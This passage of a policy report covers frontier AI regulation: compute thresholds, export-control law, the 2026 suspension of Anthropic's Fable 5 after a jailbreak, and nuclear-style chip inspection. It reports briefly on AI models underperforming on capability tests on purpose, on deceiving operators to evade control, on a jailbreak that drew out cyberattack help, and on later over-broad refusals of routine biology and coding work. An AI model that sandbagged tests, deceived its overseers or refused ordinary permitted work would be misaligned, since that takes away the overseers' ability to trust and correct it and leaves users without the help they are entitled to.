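Hooker also objects that neither the order nor the AI Act explains its threshold, which is 10²⁶ operations in the order and 10²⁵ in the Act. She argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale well enough to justify either number. In her view, counting operations also rates two models as equally risky even if only one has had safety training, and it can penalise multilingual models, which need more compute to perform equally well in each language. She also notes that the laws left basic questions of measurement open, such as whether to count every model when a company trains several separately and combines them.

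Her example from biology is particularly strong. A model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the order's biological threshold by a factor of six, but did not seem clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were also unsure about thresholds for specialised biological tools. Such tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so very many laboratories would have to report, and researchers know little about how the tools' abilities grow with scale.

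Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language model company Cohere, and its paper *The Limits of Thresholds* made similar recommendations to policymakers. Her role gives some reason to suspect self-interest, though the Cohere models she praises are small and would probably fall below a compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. They argued that compute should serve only as a first filter to pick out a few models that deserve attention, and that closer tests of those models should determine what precautions the developer must take. In their view, cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Other laws already work this way. An online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates, but the number of users doesn't determine what it must do about them.

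Using the compute threshold as a first filter, followed by reports and tests, is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the developer of a safe model loses only some time. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, since a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second filter. Distillation and efficiency gains mostly cause thresholds to miss dangerous models.

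Updating the threshold does not fully solve the problem. To keep covering models of the same capability, regulators would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. But chips also become cheaper, so the rules would apply to more and more small developers. Even if the threshold stays the same, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of models above 10²⁵ operations will grow from about 30 in April 2025 to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover the top share of each year's models, combined with an index of other risk measures. That would keep the number of covered models manageable, but models with the previous year's dangerous abilities would gradually fall outside the rules.

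The choice depends on the regulator's aim. A threshold that follows the frontier is adequate for early warning of new abilities, since it still catches most of the largest projects. But compute is the wrong tool for keeping a known ability away from criminals, for much the same reason that Toner gave against permanent containment. Toner and Fist also warned that strict duties would encourage creative accounting. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments to avoid the report. A developer has less reason to do something similar if it only has to file a report.

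### The thresholds still in force

After the American order was revoked, three laws still used training compute to decide which models to oversee. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are heavier than those in the American order, and they apply at a tenth of the compute.

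A provider can try to show that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users. So it could in principle designate a model like Kimi K2.5, if officials notice the model.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. All developers above the threshold must publish certain information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the state revised to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January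 2027.

| Rule | Training compute | Company test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | None | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
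| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

These laws adopt the weaker of the 2023 proposals, disclosure and testing, but none requires a licence, the form of approval that Altman asked for.

### Watching companies or tested capabilities

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before SB 53, describes every threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. The main alternatives to a compute threshold are to regulate certain companies, whatever model they are working on, or models that have shown certain abilities in tests.

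*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies rather than individual models. Thresholds designed around the main training run would have missed the first reasoning models, although these were plainly at the frontier. Developers may eventually update their models continuously, which would make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, while a company is easier to identify. Rules for the whole company would also cover experiments that never become products, which matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI.

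It is difficult to choose which companies to regulate. Revenue is easy to check, but a law based on revenue alone would miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a powerful model before selling anything. Spending on computing might be a better guide, though it is an indirect measure of compute. A rule for large companies would also do little about a small one that learns to imitate them cheaply.

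Tested capability is the measure closest to what people fear. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already define levels of capability in their own policies that trigger stronger security and limits on release. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra are an example.

Capability tests are slow and expensive, and they can only start once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler add that testers can rarely prove that an ability is absent, since a slightly different prompt may reveal it. A company that wants to avoid regulation could choose easy tests or train its model to do badly on them, and a model might even underperform on purpose. An outsider would need considerable access and expertise to detect this, whereas the use of 20,000 chips for five months is much harder to hide.

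These weaknesses are a reason to combine the triggers. Compute or company size can determine who has to report and admit testers, and the test results can then determine what protections the model needs. Ansari criticizes laws that look only at training but still considers compute thresholds useful for this first selection. According to Toner and Fist, a government can either start with a very high threshold and add other models when it finds a reason to, or start with a low one and let companies apply for exemptions. The low threshold misses fewer dangerous models, but it needs a regulator with enough staff to process the applications quickly.

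Some capable models will stay below the compute threshold. If their developers publish the weights, a government institute can download and test them without anyone's permission. The results would at least help defenders know what to prepare for, although the tests would come too late to stop the release.

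## What dual-use means in law, and how it came to cover AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two released AI models off the market without any compute threshold or frontier AI law. It used export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods to foreigners and which officials had built over decades around products such as lasers and machine tools. "Dual-use" has a fairly exact meaning in that law, different from what most people who worried about frontier AI in 2023 had in mind.

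### How export control works

Many of the rules begin with the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states, including the United States but not China, coordinate their export controls. Members keep one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods and technologies, such as sensors, lasers and avionics (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The arrangement is not a treaty; each member writes the lists into its own law and decides who gets a licence.

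In the United States that law is the Export Administration Regulations, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The regulations define a dual-use item as one with both commercial uses and uses in warfare or weapons proliferation. Suppose an American company wants to sell a thermal camera abroad. It has to:

1. Find the camera's Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Certain cameras come under 6A003, where the 6 stands for sensors and lasers and the A for equipment. An E in that position would mean technology, roughly the information needed to develop or make something.
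2. Check the destination. The same camera may need a licence for China but not for Canada.
3. Check the buyer and the purpose. Work on missiles, for example, can trigger a licence requirement even for an item that is on no list.
4. Apply to the bureau if the sale needs a licence and no exception applies. The bureau can approve, refuse or attach conditions.

Export controls also cover information, so emailing the design of a controlled machine to another country is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the related idea of a "deemed export". If a company in Texas releases controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

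The regulations do not cover published technology or software, meaning anything that anyone can obtain and pass on. This exclusion protects free speech and ordinary science. A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download has generally published them, so nobody needs an export licence to send them abroad. Export law therefore mainly restricts developers who keep their weights private.

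Putting an item on an export control list restricts who may receive it but does nothing to make it safe. No export official checks whether a listed laser has a working shutter, and an American manufacturer can usually sell the laser within the United States without a licence. Export control therefore does very little to stop an American criminal from using an AI model to attack an American hospital.

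### What the 2023 order meant by dual-use

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same word for something else. The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is in section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It has several elements:

| Element | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels) | Leaves out tools trained for a single task |
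| At least tens of billions of parameters | Leaves out small models, however dangerous |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Leaves out specialised software such as the toxic-molecule generator |
| Performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety | Makes danger the test, whoever causes it |
| Or "could be easily modified" to do so | Includes models that need only a little more training to become dangerous |
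| Counts even if the developer has added safeguards | Includes models that normally refuse harmful requests |

The order gave three examples of such dangers. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It might also evade human control through deception.

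The weapons example overlaps with export law, which is also meant to stop the spread of such weapons. The hacking example could apply to a military or criminal tool. But the last example, a model that deceives its own operators, has no real counterpart on a list of controlled goods. Such a model is dangerous even without a hostile buyer, so restricting where the developer sells it would not help much. A model could meet the whole definition without having any military use. "Dual-use" here meant that a generally useful model could also enable severe misuse or escape control.

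The legal consequences also differed. A developer of such a model had to report to the government, at first only if training passed the compute threshold, but could still sell the model almost anywhere. A controlled camera needs an export licence for some destinations, regardless of what its maker has reported to the government.

### The first attempt to put models on the list

The two meanings began to merge in the last week of Biden's presidency. On 13 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule that tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It classified these weights as ECCN 4E091, with 4 for computers and E for technology. The rule required an export licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the executive order had used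 to decide who had to file reports.

Export-control law fits model weights reasonably well because weights are a file, and anyone who receives a copy can keep it, as with a blueprint. A company planning to install its best model in a foreign data centre would have had to consider 4E091 first. The control did not cover open-weight models, in line with the exclusion for published material.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, including 4E091, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On 13 May, under President Trump, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule. It told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports.

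### Executive Order 14409

For the next year the Trump administration mostly tried to remove rules on AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and the administration began working on its own order. A draft in May would have given the government 90 days of access to new models, but Trump declined to sign it. He signed a 30-day version on 2 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*.

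The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence service, would designate a model that scored above a set threshold on the benchmark a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since that period ends before the partners get the model.

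The new order kept only one of the three dangers in Biden's order, hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift from AI safety to AI security, and says that the new order treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools, much like the sensors and lasers on the Wassenaar list. The two are similar, but Wassenaar's lists are public, while the order did not define "advanced cyber capabilities". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expected the definition to emerge from the classified process. A developer could ask about a particular model but could not look up the threshold.

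The order also barred reading its frontier-model section as authority for a mandatory licence. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued that the president could not have created one anyway without a law from Congress. Other lawyers thought companies would still feel pressure to join. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, foresaw no penalty for a company that stayed out, but pointed out that it might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department found a much more direct way to control a release.

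### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to a much smaller group with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 was supposed to refuse dangerous requests about hacking and biology. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Axios quoted an official as saying the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

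Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to provide information about how to carry out a cyberattack, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that this led to the government's order. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It switched off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute or so, recorded the first failure at 9:59 that night (Willison, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

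The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood from officials that the government had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This delay is similar to Toner's adaptation buffer, though very short.

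Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked hacking abilities in general. The company argued that nobody could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

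Most of what the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making it sound minor. But the government had the better opportunity to show that the danger was serious, and chose not to describe it in its letter.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) collected reactions from the first night. Some suspected revenge. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep the Pentagon from using them in autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar the British from using a chatbot. Gary Marcus feared that Chinese-born researchers at American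 companies would go home. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, had less sympathy for Anthropic, because it had advertised its model as something close to a weapon and the government had believed it. He also said that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that weeks of negotiation had brought "significant progress". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the problem Amazon's researchers had found. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. The new safeguards sent some security questions to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users soon complained that Fable 5 was also refusing basic biology questions and routine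 coding tasks, and Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" notice, which lets the bureau tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transfer. Harvard Law Review found the legal basis odd. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. It did not say which military-intelligence use concerned it. The department was now using a rule about foreign military intelligence to address the 2023 worry about a jailbroken chatbot, and the two meanings of "dual-use" had more or less merged.

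It was harder to determine whether Anthropic had exported anything. The regulations cover the *release* of technology, and Fable's customers typed questions and got answers without ever seeing the weights or the source code. The bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and had written in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

The government's best argument is probably distillation, since a foreign company that trains its own model on enough of another model's answers may be slowly acquiring the technology. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of this. In reply, Harvard Law Review compared distillation to reconstructing source code from ordinary software. Giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from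 it. The comparison is fairly convincing. Distillation also requires bulk access, so it cannot justify cutting off a foreign user who asks ten questions a day.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory might apply to a few answers, but the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. Classification 4E091 would not have helped much either, because the administration had abandoned it and it covered weights, which customers never received.

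Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was published, since it was widely available. That argument seems weak if publishing a model means handing over a copy, because nobody could download Fable 5. But the government would have had trouble making this objection. If every answer releases the model's technology, Anthropic had been releasing it to the public for three days, which begins to look like publication.

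On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government, partly on these grounds. The question was still unresolved when Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

### Treating a service as a good

A camera maker ships to an address and can ask who will use the camera. Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and many of them reached it through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned business customers that foreign staff might be using a controlled model without knowing it, for example through a sales tool or an automated agent that passes requests on. To exclude only foreigners, a company would have to know the nationality of every end user. Anthropic did not attempt this, so the restriction on foreigners cut off Americans too. Transformer argued that officials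 had intended this from the start.

Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a hacking tool. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital lost a tool for finding flaws in its own systems. For the first two weeks, the shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the American organisations using it for defence, although officials wanted time to strengthen defences.

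The new safeguards, which apply to every user, ended the dispute. Export law had no standard for such safeguards, and the government obtained them by blocking sales of the model until Anthropic agreed to change it. Under Biden's definition, safeguards made no difference to whether a model counted as dual-use, and the developer could keep selling it while filing reports. In June 2026, Anthropic's ability to sell the model at all depended on its safeguards.

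In one respect, a service is much easier to control than a good, because its provider can withdraw it from every customer at once. Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide in an evening after a single letter from the government. Customs officers cannot recall cameras that have already been sold to a thousand buyers. The same letter would have had almost no effect if the developer had already published its weights, because the copies would keep working.

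### What the government has decided since

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. On 26 June OpenAI launched the model only to a small group of partners, citing the request. Officials cleared the broad launch on 8 July, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts. The center is left-leaning, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the arrangement in nearly the same terms. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description for the leading closed developers, because although OpenAI could in theory have refused, it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

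The NSA and the other agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. So officials have presumably settled what a "covered frontier model" is but have not published the definition. The Center for American Progress explains the term by quoting a general definition of frontier models as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. That definition does not come from the order, which mentions only hacking ability.

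One decision that leaked was to exclude open-weight models from the framework. Officials told American companies about it on 4 August, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Export law already does not cover published weights, and a voluntary programme could hardly compel a Chinese company to take part. But the government can test a model that anyone can download without the developer's cooperation. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, a review that excludes them will miss hacking abilities just as they reach the most people. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, also objected that a framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before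 release*.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the administration's approach by saying that a formal regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completion. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* added that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has little to hide. In this view, the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

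This is a decent reason to keep the test questions secret, but a poor reason to hide which models must be tested. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the thresholds in export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, have been public for decades, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She suggests a public measure of computing power or capability that would tell developers when to expect a review. Hacking skill is harder to measure than key length, and computing power has the weaknesses that Hooker and others identified. But even a rough public threshold would have told Anthropic before 9 June whether to expect a review.

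Members of Congress have introduced several bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model if he discloses the decision and the company can challenge it in court, two protections that Anthropic did not have on 12 June.

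## The comparison with nuclear weapons control

Export controls let the US government stop an American company from selling a model, but they don't show other governments what American companies are training, or show the US government what Chinese companies are training. A government that suspects its rivals of racing ahead has little reason to slow its own companies down. On 22 May 2023, six days after Altman testified to the Senate, he and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested a way to address this. They wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence.

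Altman and his colleagues proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and limit how widely they deploy a system. They thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this practical. Companies could adopt such measures voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. They wanted no licences or audits for projects below the threshold, and they considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies.

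### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA dates from 1957, but its inspectors now work mainly under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check that they haven't. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to share their weapons technology and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty also calls for cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that in its early years the treaty was "more signal than barrier". France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan all stayed out at first. The treaty now has 191 signatories.

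The checks go by the name of safeguards. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the routine:

1. The country declares every facility that holds nuclear material, except mines, mills and some waste sites, and gives the IAEA the floor plans.
2. The operators keep accounts of the material that arrives, leaves and stays, and the government reports these to the IAEA.
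3. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stored material.
4. If the numbers don't add up, the IAEA asks for an explanation, measures again or requests wider access.
5. If it still cannot verify that the country is complying, it can report the case to the UN Security Council. The treaty sets no penalties, so other countries have to decide what to do.

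If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, inspectors should find 110 kg. If they find only 101 kg, the missing 9 kg is more than the "significant quantity" of 8 kg, the IAEA's estimate of how much plutonium a country needs to make one bomb. For uranium-235, the form of uranium that bomb makers need, the significant quantity is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in the low-enriched uranium that power stations use. Critics think a weapons programme could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of these amounts.

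Inspectors quickly check many containers in case someone has emptied a few, and carefully measure a random sample in case someone has skimmed a little from each. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. Verification is fairly cheap. The agency's budget for it in 2022 was about $150 million, roughly the computing cost of two training runs of 10²⁶ operations, based on Heim and Koessler's estimates.

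### What the inspectors missed

A country can keep perfect accounts of its declared nuclear material while it works on a bomb in the building next door. Iraq did almost exactly this, running a secret programme beside its declared facilities. The programme came close to producing a weapon, and other governments discovered it only after they defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

The standard safeguards agreement was not meant to find hidden facilities. According to the historians Baker cites, the negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find them, that most countries couldn't build them, and that no government would let inspectors roam its territory. Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities under such agreements without the inspectors noticing. Afina and Lewis (2023) call the IAEA's safeguarding extraordinarily successful with the exception of Iraq in *The nuclear governance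 model won't work for AI*, but that seems too generous given these three cases.

After Iraq, the IAEA drew up a voluntary supplement called the Additional Protocol, now in force in about 140 states. It lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice and wipe surfaces for particles of nuclear material. Inspectors still rely mostly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. Baker found no major failure under the stricter rules, but few countries have tested them. The main case is Iran, which denies wanting a bomb and where inspectors detected undeclared work.

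Inspectors can report a violation, but they depend on others who are able and willing to stop it. In North Korea, the first inspections used material accounting to show that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Diplomacy then failed, North Korea withdrew from the treaty, and several years later it had nuclear weapons.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine have nuclear weapons. Robichaud gives inspections only part of the credit for the lower number. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies who went without nuclear weapons, suppliers restricted exports, cheaters risked sanctions or air strikes, and most governments came to see the bomb as undesirable. An AI inspectorate would start with much less of this support.

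### Chips in the place of uranium

An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares computing with uranium. Both take expensive facilities to make and use, both can yield safe or harmful products, and both have a numerical measure of quality, which is enrichment level for uranium and operations per watt for chips. An important difference is that uranium ends up inside the bomb, while a chip can be reused to train other models. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and the closest equivalent to bomb material is the file of model weights.

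Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an inspection system for large training runs (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind). It has four parts:

- At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the piece of the model in its memory, and stores a short digital fingerprint of that copy. If the owner later alters the copy, the fingerprint no longer matches.
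- The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
- Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the owner must produce a training record that would lead to exactly that piece of model.
- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

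Inspectors could learn from a genuine training record how much compute the developer used, whether the data included hacking code, and how the model scored on tests of dangerous abilities. Repeating the training run to check the record would take as much compute as the original. Shavit wants a check that takes less compute and keeps the company's data and weights secret, which he presents as an unsolved research problem.

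| Step | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Facilities and their stocks of uranium and plutonium | Data centres and their stocks of AI chips |
| The amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | A compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations |
| Checking the accounts | Weighing, sampling, seals and cameras | Serial numbers, chip logs and training records |
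| Finding hidden activity | Intelligence tips, traces of nuclear material | Intelligence tips, chip sales and energy use |
| Response to a violation | Referral to the Security Council | No agreed procedure; suppliers might refuse to sell more chips |

The second row is the weakest match because nobody can say what a model trained with 10²⁶ operations will be able to do. The IAEA can explain its 8 kg figure by the amount of material needed for a bomb, even if critics dispute that figure.

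Baker, who did his research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic. He expected the main resistance to come from companies and governments worried about their secrets, but nuclear inspectors have worked around even greater concerns about secrecy. Under one treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through a soft cover that hid their technical details. Baker thought AI developers could accept similar inspections once engineers had built ways to check chips without revealing other information. He also recommended starting with an incomplete system, because the IAEA began with small research reactors and took decades to get permission to inspect more.

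### How many chips to inspect

Suppose 5% of all chips took part in an undeclared training run, and that inspecting one of those chips always reveals it. A chip chosen at random has a 95% chance of being innocent, so the chance that n chips are all innocent is 0.95ⁿ. For a 90% chance of finding at least one guilty chip, inspectors need:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.10, so n ≥ log 0.10 ÷ log 0.95 ≈ 44.9

Inspectors have to check 45 chips, whether there are ten thousand in total or ten million, because the number of checks depends on the share of chips involved in a violation. At 1%, they need 230 checks. The 20,000 chips that could reach 10²⁶ operations in five months would be only 0.2% of a stock of ten million, and finding one of them would take about 1,150 checks.

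This assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of chips and choose from it at random, and that the owner can't swap a chip or clean its log once they have chosen. It also assumes that an inspection always reveals the violation, but that matters less. In Shavit's calculations, each chip saves a copy about once every ten days, so a chip that trains for a month has a 95% chance of having saved at least one, which raises the number of checks needed from 45 to 48. Chips missing from the list are a much bigger problem. If the 5% of chips used in the violation are in an undeclared warehouse, the inspectors can check every chip on the list and find nothing, much as they did in Iraq.

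Shavit estimated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end:

| Training compute of the forbidden run | Inspections a year, if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | 60 | 6,020 |

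The largest training runs are the easiest to catch because they use the most chips. The figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, since a copy of the model saved before a run passes the limit does not show that the run broke it. A regulator can allow for this by setting the limit lower.

Shavit assumed that a worldwide system to catch training runs of 10²⁵ operations would cover ten million chips, each three times as fast as the best of 2023. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

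The estimate is less reassuring if the number of chips keeps growing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that by 2030 a single training run might use the equivalent of tens of millions of 2023 chips. More efficient training also makes runs harder to find, because they need fewer chips. Some gaps would remain however many inspectors there were. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features. Some of the same chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish this work from training, so he would have to exempt part of the stock.

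### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should own the dangerous materials instead of inspecting them. A committee that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, concluded that ordinary inspections would not be enough. It wanted an Atomic Development Authority to control the world's supply of uranium and thorium, starting at the mine. Once the controls were in place, the United States would give up its bombs.

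President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch told the delegates on 14 June that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee's version of the plan relied on openness and cooperation with the Soviet Union rather than on immediate punishment. Baruch had added swift punishments, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

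Moscow found the Baruch Plan's sequence hard to accept, because other countries would submit to intrusive inspections first and the Americans only promised to disarm later. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a June 2026 post on LessWrong, the Soviets demanded changes, and the negotiations dragged on until they tested their own bomb in 1949. The weaker IAEA was founded eight years after that test.

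The plan might have failed even with better terms. Robichaud thinks neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat, and he quotes the former Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, who was certain that Stalin would never have given up building one. Zaidi and Dafoe found in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that such radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

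OpenAI's 2023 post also mentioned a joint project, set up by the major governments, that many existing efforts would join. The project would face the problem Baruch's plan faced, of which side goes first. If the United States asked China to open its data centres while American companies kept the best models, China, whose open-weight models are only months behind, would have good reason to stall and try to catch up. American intelligence also underestimated how close the Soviets were to a bomb. In 1949 it thought they would most likely have one by the middle of 1953, but they tested one within months.

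### Withholding the ingredients

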